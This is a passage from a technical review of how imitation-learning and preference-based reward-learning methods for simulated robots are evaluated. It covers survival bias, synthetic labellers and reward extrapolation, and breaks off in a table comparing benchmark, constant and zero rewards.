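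The Humanoid results for the two older methods show how normalised scores can hide poor imitation. One method matches the expert's average on a fixed list of features, and the other guards against the feature on which the imitator does worst. Their returns were between 5,093 and 5,412, or 0.53 to 0.56 when normalised, which is about halfway up a results plot. But 5,000 of those points were for survival, and the rest correspond to between 1 and 5 metres of travel in 15 seconds, ignoring the penalty for effort. In five of the six results, the return varied by only about 17 to 25 points between episodes. Returns would have varied much more if the robots had run well and fallen at different moments, so these robots almost certainly stood still or shuffled.

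GAIL's Humanoid earned a return of about 10,200, which corresponds to running at least 62 metres at over 4 metres per second. With 240 demonstrations, its return varied much less between episodes than the expert's, with a standard deviation of 61 points compared with 1,751, perhaps because the expert sometimes fell. Ho and Ermon cite a result that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a perfect imitator's return would have varied as much as the expert's. GAIL's steadier policy is therefore a less exact imitation, though it is better for someone who wants a running robot.

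### What thinning the demonstrations does to the comparison

Thinning the demonstrations probably hurts cloning more than it hurts GAIL, which would explain why Kostrikov and colleagues call cloning competitive on full trajectories. Thinning removes 95% of cloning's training examples. It also leaves GAIL's classifier with fewer examples, but fifty snapshots spread across an episode still show the expert's typical postures and speeds, and GAIL can learn the movements in between through trial and error.

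Thinning also doesn't resemble a situation people are likely to face. Demonstrations can be scarce because recording them takes a person's time, but anyone who recorded a full demonstration would keep all of it. A benchmark could make the data scarce more realistically by giving every method a few complete episodes.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues gave each method one complete 1,000-step episode to imitate. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, behavioral cloning averaged 4.6 and GAIL averaged 1.9. The scores were close only because neither method learned to run.

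The number of episodes may matter as much as the number of steps. In Ho and Ermon's experiment, cloning scored 0.54 on Hopper with about 900 pairs from 18 thinned demonstrations. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, it scored 1.5 out of 100 on Hopper with 1,000 pairs from a single episode. The two papers used different experts and code, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a single episode contains few examples of how the expert recovers from a slightly different posture, which a cloned policy needs once it starts to drift.

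The evidence shows that GAIL beats behavioural cloning when demonstrations are few and thinned and tens of millions of practice steps are available, but not that it does so in general. Those steps take only computing time in a simulator but could be impractical on a real robot, where cloning might be the better choice even with a lower return. Cloning also needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task in Ho and Ermon's experiments.

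A comparison can also favour whichever method its researchers tuned most carefully. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, tried to avoid this by implementing a range of methods in one set-up and tuning them automatically. They mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods, partly because adversarial training can be unstable. This is a reason to doubt that GAIL's early lead showed it was the best method, though it doesn't show that cloning is best, since other imitation methods are also non-adversarial.

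### Half a million imitators

Orsini and colleagues tested adversarial imitation on a much larger scale. They built one program with more than 50 settings, such as the reward formula, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the size of each network, and trained over 500,000 agents with randomly chosen combinations of them. They used ten tasks, one for each of the five standard robots and five with a simulated hand. For the standard robots, they took 11 demonstrations from agents trained with SAC and again kept only every twentieth step.

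The researchers scored each agent by its average return over the course of training, so agents that learned faster scored higher. To judge a design choice, they took the 95th percentile of the scores for all agents that used it, which is roughly the score someone could expect from trying 13 random settings and keeping the best. They varied all the choices at once, which helps avoid the common mistake of testing one choice while holding fixed another that interacts with it.

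The settings mattered a great deal on some robots and very little on others. In the first sweep, the 90th-percentile agent had a normalised score of 0.99 on Hopper but 0.06 on Humanoid. A Hopper result is therefore weak evidence of how hard a method is to tune. Orsini and colleagues then removed the clearly bad options and ran a second sweep, in which the 90th-percentile agent scored 0.51 on Humanoid. A motionless robot would score 0.54 on their scale, so the robot may still not have been running.

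Several findings make it harder to credit a good score to a new algorithm:

- Rescaling the observations often had a larger effect than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. It could help or hurt, depending on the robot.
- On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, extra measures to stop the classifier from overfitting made little or no difference. They helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks.
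- Where such measures did help, standard ones from supervised learning often worked about as well as ones designed for adversarial training.
- Starting from a cloned policy gave very little benefit in most environments. Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning significantly, but the cloned policy usually deteriorated quickly because the untrained classifier and value network gave it bad guidance.

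Researchers could easily combine a new reward formula with a different way of rescaling observations and credit the formula with the whole gain. Orsini and colleagues also confirmed that without a learned reward for the absorbing state, the always-positive formula performed best on robots whose episodes end when they fall, largely because of its built-in bias.

Many of the imitators also outscored their experts. In the second sweep, a Hopper imitator at the 95th percentile scored 1.20, a return of about 3,350 against the expert's 2,798. If both stayed upright for the full episode, the imitator travelled at least 18.8 metres and the expert about 14.4. The sweep ranks settings by return, so it favours imitators that run further than the expert they are supposed to copy.

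Choosing settings this way also requires the benchmark reward. Someone who uses imitation because no reward function exists would have to choose settings another way, and might end up with much worse ones.

### Demonstrations from people

Most of these experiments use demonstrations from trained agents, but in practice people often give the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues compared the two kinds on two hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. They had no human demonstrations for the standard robots.

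The best design choices depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained agents or people. The reward formula $\log D-\log(1-D)$ worked best with trained agents, while $-\log(1-D)$ did better with people. Human demonstrations also required smaller classifiers and stronger measures against overfitting. Showing the classifier the demonstrator's actions helped on most tasks with trained agents, but it was better to leave them out with human demonstrations.

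One plausible reason is that people may pause to think before acting, so the recording mostly shows them doing nothing in a given state and only occasionally making the important movement. Another is that people could end a demonstration whenever they thought the task was done, while the imitator always had to continue for 200 steps, so it could not match the human recordings exactly.

The better reward formula may have changed because, with a perfect classifier, each formula makes the imitator minimise a different measure of mismatch with the demonstrator. The penalty for entering a state that the demonstrator never visits is infinite under $\log D-\log(1-D)$ but finite under $-\log(1-D)$, which is therefore more forgiving when some mismatch is unavoidable.

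The returns on these tasks are also a poor measure of how closely an imitator's behaviour matches the demonstrations. The human demonstrations for hammering had an average return of 3,071, partly because some of them were probably failures, while trained agents averaged 12,794. The best imitator of the human demonstrations scored 5.55 on the normalised scale, where an imitator that behaved like the people would score about 1. Its score corresponds to a return of about 18,300, well above the trained agents' average. This was the best result from about 25,000 settings, so it isn't typical.

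The results from the two hand tasks weaken the assumption that a method tuned on demonstrations from trained agents will work as well with human demonstrations. They can't show how human demonstrations would change the results for walking robots, and Orsini and colleagues are cautious about generalising from them. But if the ranking of methods can change with the demonstrator, performing best on the standard robots only supports a claim about copying trained agents.

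### One demonstration on the standard robots

Yang and colleagues designed LWAIL to imitate an expert from the states in one episode, without seeing the expert's actions. LWAIL first trains a network on 10,000 pairs of successive states from random movement. The network learns to place states close together if the robot can easily get from one to the other. LWAIL then trains a policy to reduce the Wasserstein distance between its states and the expert's, using the network to measure how far apart states are.

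They trained each method for a million steps and repeated most of the experiments five times. Their scores come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded data with fixed reference returns for each robot, so the demonstrator doesn't score exactly 100:

| Policy | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 113.2 | 88.4 | 106.8 | 117.0 | 106.4 |
| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
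| LWAIL without the learned closeness | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
| DIFO | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| WDAIL | 107.7 | 38.3 | 126.1 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| DiffAIL | 95.5 | 33.4 | 133.9 | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| GAIL | 7.8 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −2.0 | 1.9 |

LWAIL has the highest average across the four robots, but WDAIL and DiffAIL both average higher when HalfCheetah is excluded. LWAIL was trained on less information, because the other two methods were also given the expert's actions.

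LWAIL's HalfCheetah result is a good one to lead with, because LWAIL matched the demonstrator there and survival bias can't have helped. Survival bias may have helped on the other three robots, since LWAIL's reward always lies between 0 and 1.

The scores also look different if the goal is to match the demonstrator. On Walker2d, DiffAIL had the highest score, 25% above the demonstrator's, but LWAIL's was within one point of the demonstrator's. Across the four robots, LWAIL's scores differed from the demonstrator's by about 8 points on average, DIFO's by 14 and WDAIL's by 26. By this measure LWAIL's lead is clearer than the average scores suggest, although matching the demonstrator's return doesn't prove that a method reproduced its behaviour.

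GAIL had a million practice steps here, but its own paper used 25 million on these robots. This result is therefore good evidence that GAIL learns slowly, but weak evidence of how well it would eventually do. The row without the learned closeness is more useful for judging what that new idea contributes, which is almost nothing on Hopper, a little on HalfCheetah and a lot on Walker2d and Ant.

### Imitators that survive without walking

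In *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the movement itself. They trained a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to imitate a clip of a person walking forward. The training had no separate reward for speed, so any walking had to come from the demonstration.

The paper compares several ways of turning the clip into a reward. Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP) uses a classifier, much as GAIL does. A simpler method finds the moments in the clip that resemble the robot's recent movement, averages what the person did next, and rewards the robot for getting close to that average. The paper's own method, FMP, trains a network on points along paths from the robot's current movements to the demonstrated ones, and uses the network's output as the reward.

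Each method trained for 50 million steps, once with episodes that started in postures from the clip and once with episodes that started from a fixed standing pose. Zou and colleagues then ran 1,024 episodes of up to 500 steps (10 seconds). They measured speed in the second half of the episode, using up to 64 robots that were still standing. Leg movement is relative to the demonstration, where 1 is an equal range:

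| Start | Method | Average steps | Falls | Speed (m/s) | Leg movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture from the clip | FMP | 500.0 | 0 | 0.727 | 1.12 |
| Posture from the clip | AMP | 498.8 | 3 | 0.478 | 1.04 |
| Posture from the clip | Averaged target | 499.3 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.03 |
| Fixed pose | FMP | 469.4 | 129 | 0.338 | 0.75 |
| Fixed pose | AMP | 500.0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.03 |
| Fixed pose | Averaged target | 500.0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.14 |

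From the fixed pose, AMP and the averaged target never fell, but they barely moved. FMP was the only one of the three that walked, but it fell in about 13% of episodes, so ranking them by survival would put it last.

Adding a reward for distance wouldn't necessarily fix this. The standard Humanoid formula gives 5 points per step for survival and uses a weight of 1.25 for forward movement. Under that formula, the motionless robots would earn 2,500 points. FMP's robot, which walked 2.97 metres on average, would earn about 2,530, ignoring effort, which is only around 1% more.

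The averaged target failed because it was a body that glides forward on nearly still legs, which a walking robot can't reproduce. The clip contains moments with the left leg swinging forward and moments with the right leg swinging forward, and averaging them gives legs that hardly move. Zou and colleagues found that averaging removed about 90% of the leg speed but kept a forward speed of over 0.8 metres per second.

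AMP failed when episodes began with the robot standing in a fixed pose, but it walked at 0.478 metres per second when they began in postures from the clip. The fixed pose may be so unlike the demonstration that the classifier's output can't show which small changes would help, but Zou and colleagues say their experiments don't establish this as the only cause. The standard benchmarks may not reveal this weakness, because the imitator starts in nearly the same posture as the expert did.

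Even a direct distance between movements can mislead. Zou and colleagues also computed one based on the same idea as the Wasserstein distance. By this measure, starting from the fixed pose, the motionless AMP robot was closer to the demonstrations (0.424) than a robot that moved its legs through two thirds of the demonstrated range without getting anywhere (0.526). FMP and a simplified version of it tied at 0.285, although FMP walked more than twice as fast and fell about half as often.

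The experiment used one clip, one simulated robot and one training run per method, so it can't establish that FMP is better than AMP in general. The amount of training also mattered. After 30 million steps, FMP's robot survived almost to the end of each episode but walked at only 0.005 metres per second. It reached 0.338 metres per second only at 50 million steps.

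## Judging rewards learned from preferences and rankings

An imitator copies a demonstration, mistakes and all. A learner that is also told which of two runs is better can try to infer what made it better, and then do more of that than either run did. This is why papers on rankings and preferences often report that a robot outperformed its demonstrator. How much such a result means depends on where the comparisons came from, which for simulated robots is usually the benchmark reward.

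### Turning comparisons into a reward

Most of these methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. A network predicts a reward for every step, and $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$ are the totals for clips A and B. The model then predicts that a judge will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R_A}}{e^{\hat R_A}+e^{\hat R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_A-\hat R_B)}}.$$

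Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big].$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B, and a tie sets both weights to 0.5.

Suppose the network gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 2. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If the judge chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the totals a little. If the judge chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about 2.7 times as large. If the judge calls a tie, the loss is 0.81, which falls to 0.69 if the two totals become equal.

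Only the difference between the totals matters, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. The scale of the rewards is also poorly determined. If every label agrees with the network, doubling all the rewards always lowers the loss (from 0.31 to 0.13 in the example), so researchers must fix the scale some other way.

Under this model, a single careless answer can produce a large loss. If the gap is 10 points and the judge presses the wrong key, the loss for that pair is 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss from any single mistake at about 3. They also trained three networks on different samples of the labels, averaged their outputs, and mostly asked about pairs on which the networks disagreed, although choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks.

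Fitting the network to each clip's true total reward worked much worse on the robots than fitting it to comparisons, even though the total contains more information. This is probably because the totals vary so much in size that they are hard to predict.

### Seven hundred labels from people

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, including Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant. They report that with 700 comparisons, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on the benchmark reward on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Each comparison used two 1.5-second clips, so 700 comparisons amount to about 35 minutes of footage.

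In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", training with 1,400 synthetic labels worked slightly better than training on the benchmark reward itself. The paper's explanation is that the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before high reward, which makes it easier to learn from. If so, the learned reward helped because it differed from the benchmark reward. A matching score is therefore weak evidence that the two functions match.

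Human labels were half as efficient as synthetic labels on some tasks and up to equally efficient on others. This estimate is rough because each human curve shows one training run, while each synthetic curve shows five. One of the researchers provided the HalfCheetah labels because time was short, and the Hopper curve is irregular because a contractor didn't follow the labelling schedule.

The instructions to the contractors also affect what the human results mean. For Hopper and Walker, contractors were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height to break near-ties. For HalfCheetah, they were told that the robot should move right as fast as possible. These rules describe the main part of the benchmark reward. The experiment therefore tested whether people can judge distance in short clips and whether the method tolerates their errors,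 but not whether the method can learn a preference that nobody has written down.

Dropping the torque penalty, which people can't see in a video, changes little on Hopper but a lot on Ant. Readers therefore can't compare the published Ant curves with Ant returns from other papers, or convert them into metres with the standard formula.

Ant was also the task on which human feedback worked significantly better than the synthetic judge's. The contractors favored an Ant that stood upright and used speed to the right only to break ties. Christiano and colleagues think this preference guided training well. The benchmark reward already had a similar bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

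This result shows that labels can contain helpful information that a formula lacks. But the researchers put that information into the instructions, so the human and synthetic judges were applying different rules. A synthetic judge that put posture first and speed second might have done just as well, but nobody tested one. The result also comes from a single run.

### The backflip and its formula

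The Hopper backflip is better evidence for learning from people because the benchmark reward was not used. After 900 comparisons, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. The researchers labelled both sets of comparisons themselves and reported no success rate or count of completed flips. The videos show that the method can produce an unusual behaviour on request, but not how reliably it would do so with another person's labels or in another training run.

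The backflip later became a synthetic benchmark too. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) trained Hopper to flip using comparisons between trajectories predicted by a learned physics model. A hand-written backflip reward, which they credit to Christiano and colleagues, supplied the labels. So although the backflip had been used to show why preferences are needed, a formula can specify it at least well enough to label clips.

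Liu and colleagues say their backflip suggests that the method can learn behaviours for which a reward is hard to write by hand. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because the answer to every question came from a hand-written reward. They list these synthetic labels as a limitation. They could also have used a formula to score each flip, which would have added a measure that the original videos lacked, but their evidence for the backflip is a sequence of pictures.

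### T-REX: ranking a learner's early attempts

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The method learns from a fixed set of ranked demonstrations and needs no labels while the policy trains. They tested it on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant.

To get demonstrations of varying quality, the researchers trained an agent on the benchmark reward with PPO and saved its policy every five training steps, up to 500. They ran each saved policy for one trajectory of 1,000 steps and ranked the trajectories by benchmark return. They kept only the worst trajectories and grouped them into overlapping sets called stages. Stage 1 for Hopper, for example, contains the nine worst trajectories.

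T-REX learned its reward from 5,000 random pairs of 50-step clips. The clip from the higher-ranked trajectory counted as the better one, even if the robot stumbled in it. Stage 1 for Hopper has only 36 pairs of trajectories, so all 5,000 labels come from 36 comparisons. T-REX trained five networks on different random pairs, rescaled their outputs to a common size and averaged them. PPO then trained a new policy on the averaged reward.

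The new policy's reward also included the benchmark's control penalty, which Brown and colleagues describe as a standard safety assumption in robotics. They checked that a policy trained on the penalty alone doesn't move forward. The check is fairly easy to pass, because a robot minimizes the penalty by applying no torque. It does show that the forward movement came from something other than the penalty, but T-REX was still given one term of the hidden formula and didn't have to learn it.

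Each policy's score is the robot's final position along the track, which excludes the survival bonus. The table gives average distances in metres over five training runs with five episodes each. BCO is a form of behavioural cloning that infers the demonstrator's actions from its movements.

| Robot and stage | Trajectories | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
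| HalfCheetah 2 | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
| Hopper 1 | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Ant 1 | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant 2 | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

PPO trained directly on the benchmark reward reached 199 metres on HalfCheetah, 15.9 on Hopper and 182 on Ant. T-REX came close to PPO's distance on Hopper and reached 72% of PPO's distance on HalfCheetah in stage 3.

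T-REX's clear failure was on Ant. In stage 2, it travelled less than a seventh as far as the best demonstration. In stage 1, it tripled the best demonstration's distance, but it covered only 4.9 metres in 50 seconds, which barely counts as walking. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward tracked the true return less closely on Ant than on the other robots. The control penalty may also have contributed, since with the standard weights it averages about 1.3 per step for random torques on Ant, while the networks' outputs had a standard deviation of about 1.

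The Hopper results are harder to interpret. GAIL, which received no rankings, also beat the best demonstration in all three stages, and in stage 2 it went slightly further than T-REX. On HalfCheetah, GAIL never came close to the best demonstration. The results probably differ because Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so a reward that happens to favour staying upright also increases the distance travelled.

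Brown and colleagues do not explain how they handled falls. They say every trajectory had 1,000 steps, but an early Hopper policy would normally fall long before that. If falls ended episodes during training, the arbitrary constant in the learned reward could have encouraged the robot either to stay upright or to fall. The HalfCheetah results, in which T-REX beat the best demonstration by between 37% and 275%, are more reliable because falls do not end episodes in that benchmark.

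### Rankings from the clock or from noise

T-REX can also work without anyone ranking the trajectories. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues ordered them by when the learning agent produced them, assuming that later attempts are better. On most stages, the results were similar to those from ordering by benchmark return. In stage 3, HalfCheetah travelled 155 metres with the time-based order, compared with 143 with the return-based order, though the time-based result varied much more. However, the learning agent was improving at the benchmark reward, so the reward formula still indirectly determined the order.

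*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which uses noise to produce the ranking instead of requiring one to be supplied. D-REX clones a mediocre demonstrator, then runs the clone with more and more random actions mixed in. It assumes that more noise means worse behaviour, ranks the runs accordingly and passes the ranking to T-REX. For each robot, the researchers used 20 noise levels with five runs each, so one demonstration became 100 ranked trajectories.

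On HalfCheetah, the demonstrator's return was 188 and D-REX's was 973. The distance covered rose from at least 9 metres to at least 49, and the speed from roughly 0.2 to 1 metre per second. On Hopper, D-REX's average return was 2,072, above the best demonstration's 1,168 but below GAIL's average of 2,700. D-REX's returns on Hopper had a standard deviation of 1,574, so the robot did well in some episodes and badly in others. These figures are for the best of three training runs, and choosing the best run requires the benchmark reward.

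D-REX reduces the circularity in one respect, because its ranking comes from the assumption that adding noise worsens performance, not from the benchmark formula. The assumption is very reasonable for a walking robot, since random torques slow it down or make it fall. Brown and colleagues confirmed on Hopper and HalfCheetah that returns fell almost steadily as they added noise. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a paper on learning from demonstrators of different skill, warns that the assumption may not hold in more complex settings. It also criticises T-REX and D-REX for training the policy on a fixed reward, which can be unreliable in situations the demonstrations never covered.

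The D-REX paper also proves a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. If $J^*$ is the best possible discounted return and $J_D$ is the demonstrator's, the condition is

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's.

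Suppose the best HalfCheetah runs at 4 metres per second, the discount factor is 0.99, and effort and $\epsilon_\Phi$ are negligible. If the demonstrator crawls at 0.2 metres per second, the left side is 380, and the guarantee holds even if the learned reward is wrong by up to 1.9 points per step in every state. With a demonstrator that runs at 3.5 metres per second, the limit on that error falls to 0.25. The guarantee is much easier to meet with a bad demonstrator, so beating one by several hundred per cent is weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate.

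### What "better than the demonstrator" means here

The T-REX robot experiments used the benchmark reward to train the demonstrator and to rank its trajectories. The forward term of that reward measures the same thing as the final score, in different units. Forward velocity is also an input to the reward network. Higher-ranked clips have higher forward velocity, so a network could do well by learning to give more reward for higher velocity.

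The best HalfCheetah demonstration in stage 1 averaged 0.25 metres per second, and T-REX's policy reached 0.94, so the learned reward had to extrapolate beyond the speeds in the demonstrations. The reward networks are made of piecewise linear units, so their output becomes linear far enough outside the training data. That is the right form for the forward reward, which is also linear in velocity, but the same extrapolation would be risky for many other goals.

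Christiano and colleagues similarly note that the benchmark rewards in their own robot tasks are quadratic in the observed features, so a much simpler model than a neural network would have been enough if they had cared only about those tasks.

Rankings alone can't show whether continuing a trend beyond the best demonstration is an improvement. Suppose the designer of the HalfCheetah task wanted a steady 0.5 metres per second. All the stage 1 demonstrations average less than that, so, ignoring effort, the designer would rank them in the same order as someone who wanted maximum speed, and T-REX would learn the same reward. Its policy would miss the target by 0.44 metres per second, while the best demonstration misses by only 0.25.

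The videos fit this interpretation. In stage 1, where the demonstrator crawls, Brown and colleagues describe T-REX's policy as a similar but faster crawl. T-REX learned a nearly optimal gait only in stage 3, where the demonstrations were much better.

Extending one direction is still an achievement when the network has to learn which direction matters. In HalfCheetah, it had to do so from 17 inputs and nine bad trajectories, several of which probably also differed in posture and joint speed. This can fail even when the formula is just as simple, as it did on Ant, perhaps because forward velocity is only one of more than 100 inputs there. Rankings also rule out a reward of zero everywhere, since it can't explain why one trajectory ranks above another. Plain demonstrations allow that reward because it makes any demonstration optimal.

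Results on Atari games suggest that T-REX can work even when no single observed number reveals the reward. The network saw screen images with the score covered up, and T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of eight games. However, a high score did not always mean that T-REX had learned the reward well. On Q\*bert, it scored 32,346 against the best demonstration's 800 because the policy had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, although the learned reward predicted the true returns poorly. On Hero, a maze game with several objectives, T-REX scored zero.

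The comparison with GAIL is also limited, because in the robot experiments GAIL received all the demonstrations, good and bad, without the rankings. GAIL aims only to match its demonstrations, so a perfect imitator of the HalfCheetah stage 3 data would reproduce a mixture of 24 runs, most of them slower than the best. T-REX's lead of 143 metres to 26 shows that rankings are useful for going faster, but not that T-REX makes better use of the same information.

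### What a known formula makes possible

Researchers have a good reason to accept this circularity. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning, that nobody has direct access to a person's reward function. If a robot trained on human labels does badly, the cause could be poor labels, a poor reward network or poor policy training. When a formula generates the labels, researchers can measure how much of the goal the robot achieved and repeat the experiment as often as they like.

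Researchers can also check a learned reward without training a policy, but only because the true reward is a known formula. Brown and colleagues plotted the return that T-REX predicted for each trajectory against its true return, including trajectories far better than any it had learned from. The two matched closely on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but less closely on Ant. A close match is better evidence about the reward than the distance a policy travels, because a policy can travel far for reasons other than a good reward.

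"Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations", which introduced T-REX, also tested the method on rankings with a known amount of error. For stage 1 of Hopper, it swapped neighbouring trajectories in the ranking at random, with nine training runs at each level of error. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs (five or six of the 36) were in the wrong order. No person ranked the robot demonstrations, but crowdworkers ranked the Atari ones. Their rankings agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games.

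Researchers can use a formula to test whether a method recovers a simple goal from comparisons with few or no errors. Showing that the method learns what people want requires further evidence, because people's judgements may differ from the formula in ways that random errors don't reproduce.

### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

A simulated teacher that is always right is an unrealistic stand-in for a person, so B-Pref provides six simulated teachers, each with at most one weakness. The last column shows how each would compare clip A, which has a true total reward of 3, with clip B, which has a total of 2.

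| Teacher | Rule | Response to A = 3, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the higher total | A |
| Stoc | picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities | A 73% of the time |
| Mistake | reverses the correct answer 10% of the time | A 90% of the time |
| Skip | discards the pair if both totals are below a threshold | no answer if the threshold is above 3 |
| Equal | declares a tie if the gap is below a threshold | tie if the threshold is above 1 |
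| Myopic | gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it | depends on when the rewards came |

Stoc errs mostly on close calls, whereas Mistake errs at random, like someone who sometimes presses the wrong key. If the gap between two clips grows to 5 points, Stoc picks the better one more than 99% of the time, but Mistake still gets one answer in ten wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested two methods with these teachers. PrefPPO is their version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE explores the environment before collecting any feedback from the teacher, and it reuses old experience. They tested both on two robot-arm tasks and on two walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, one with a two-legged walker and one with a four-legged robot. Each result summarises ten training runs and is expressed as a fraction of what reinforcement learning achieved with the benchmark reward.

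Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers, which sometimes give wrong labels. On the four-legged robot, teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs were more useful than the Oracle teacher, which always picks a winner, however small the difference. Training the reward network on softened labels, a standard remedy for label errors, didn't help.

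T-REX tolerated 15% errors, but its errors differed from Mistake's. They came from swapping neighbours in a ranking, which mostly confuses trajectories of similar quality, and T-REX's clip-level labels are noisy anyway. Mistake also reverses comparisons between very good and very bad clips. A claim that a method is robust to a certain percentage of wrong labels therefore means little unless it describes which labels were wrong.

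All six teachers also base their labels on the benchmark's reward formula. They misreport, overlook or discount parts of the reward, but none of them takes account of anything the formula leaves out. The contractors who put an upright Ant before a fast one valued something outside the formula, so no setting of B-Pref's teachers would reproduce their labels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each teacher may not match real human behaviour and suggest combining several weaknesses, which would make the errors more realistic but leave the labels based on the same formula.

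### Labels that contain more than a preference

Synthetic labels can also give the learner more information than a person would. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the judge rate how strongly it prefers a clip, on a scale from 0 to 1 with 0.5 for a tie. The "human" judge in their algorithm is a formula that uses each clip's benchmark reward. They report higher returns on MuJoCo robots than with plain choices.

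Their formula bases the strength of a preference only on the better clip's reward, not on the gap between the two clips' rewards. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10. If the left clip earns 9 and the right one 8.9, the label is 0.95, a very strong preference between two clips with almost equal rewards. If they earn 2 and 0, the label is only 0.6. Each label therefore gives the learner a rough measure of the better clip's benchmark reward. The improvement may come from this extra information, so it is poor evidence of how people's weaker preferences would affect training.

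*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy directly on preferences between two actions in the same state, with no separate reward network. In the paper's MuJoCo experiments, the preferences come from Q-values, which estimate the future reward after each action. The algorithm learns these estimates from the benchmark reward as it trains, and labels the action with the higher estimate as preferred.

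Khorasani and colleagues' method matched or beat the standard algorithm SAC on Walker2d, Hopper, Swimmer and Humanoid, with five training runs of 10 million steps each, and its learning curves were smoother. They conclude that with suitable preferences, "numerical rewards can be dropped without losing performance". But the preferences came from Q-values trained on the numerical rewards, so the result doesn't show that the robots could have learned without the benchmark reward. It does support the method as another way to update a policy when rewards are available.

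The algorithm also uses far more labels than people could provide. It generates 256 new comparisons at every update, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors supplied 700 for a whole experiment.

In a separate test on a small grid world, Khorasani and colleagues withheld the rewards and simulated a panel of annotators who choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The main result uses the majority vote of 500 annotators for each comparison. If two trajectories differ by only 0.2 points, one annotator picks the better one 55% of the time, but a majority of 500 picks it about 99% of the time. The panel is therefore nearly a perfect judge, although Khorasani and colleagues report the same pattern with smaller panels. They leave larger tests with real human feedback to future work.

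## Testing whether the learned reward did the work

When a robot trained on a learned reward scores well, the score may come mostly from the recorded data, the rule that ends episodes or the training algorithm, rather than from the learned reward. The simplest check is to train the same algorithm on a trivial reward, such as zero at every step, and see how far the score drops. If it hardly drops, the original score is no evidence that the method learned a good reward.

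### Fixed datasets with the rewards removed

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran this check before testing their own preference method. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without interacting with the simulator. The recordings came from D4RL, which labels its datasets by the policy that produced them. "Random" data come from a policy that acts at random, "medium" data from a mediocre one and "expert" data from a nearly optimal one.

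They trained on each dataset in three ways: with the benchmark reward, with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero. They tried four algorithms and list the returns for one, Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), averaged over three training runs. The last row is for a task in which a ball rolls through a maze to a target.

| Dataset | Benchmark reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
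|---|---|---|---|---|---|
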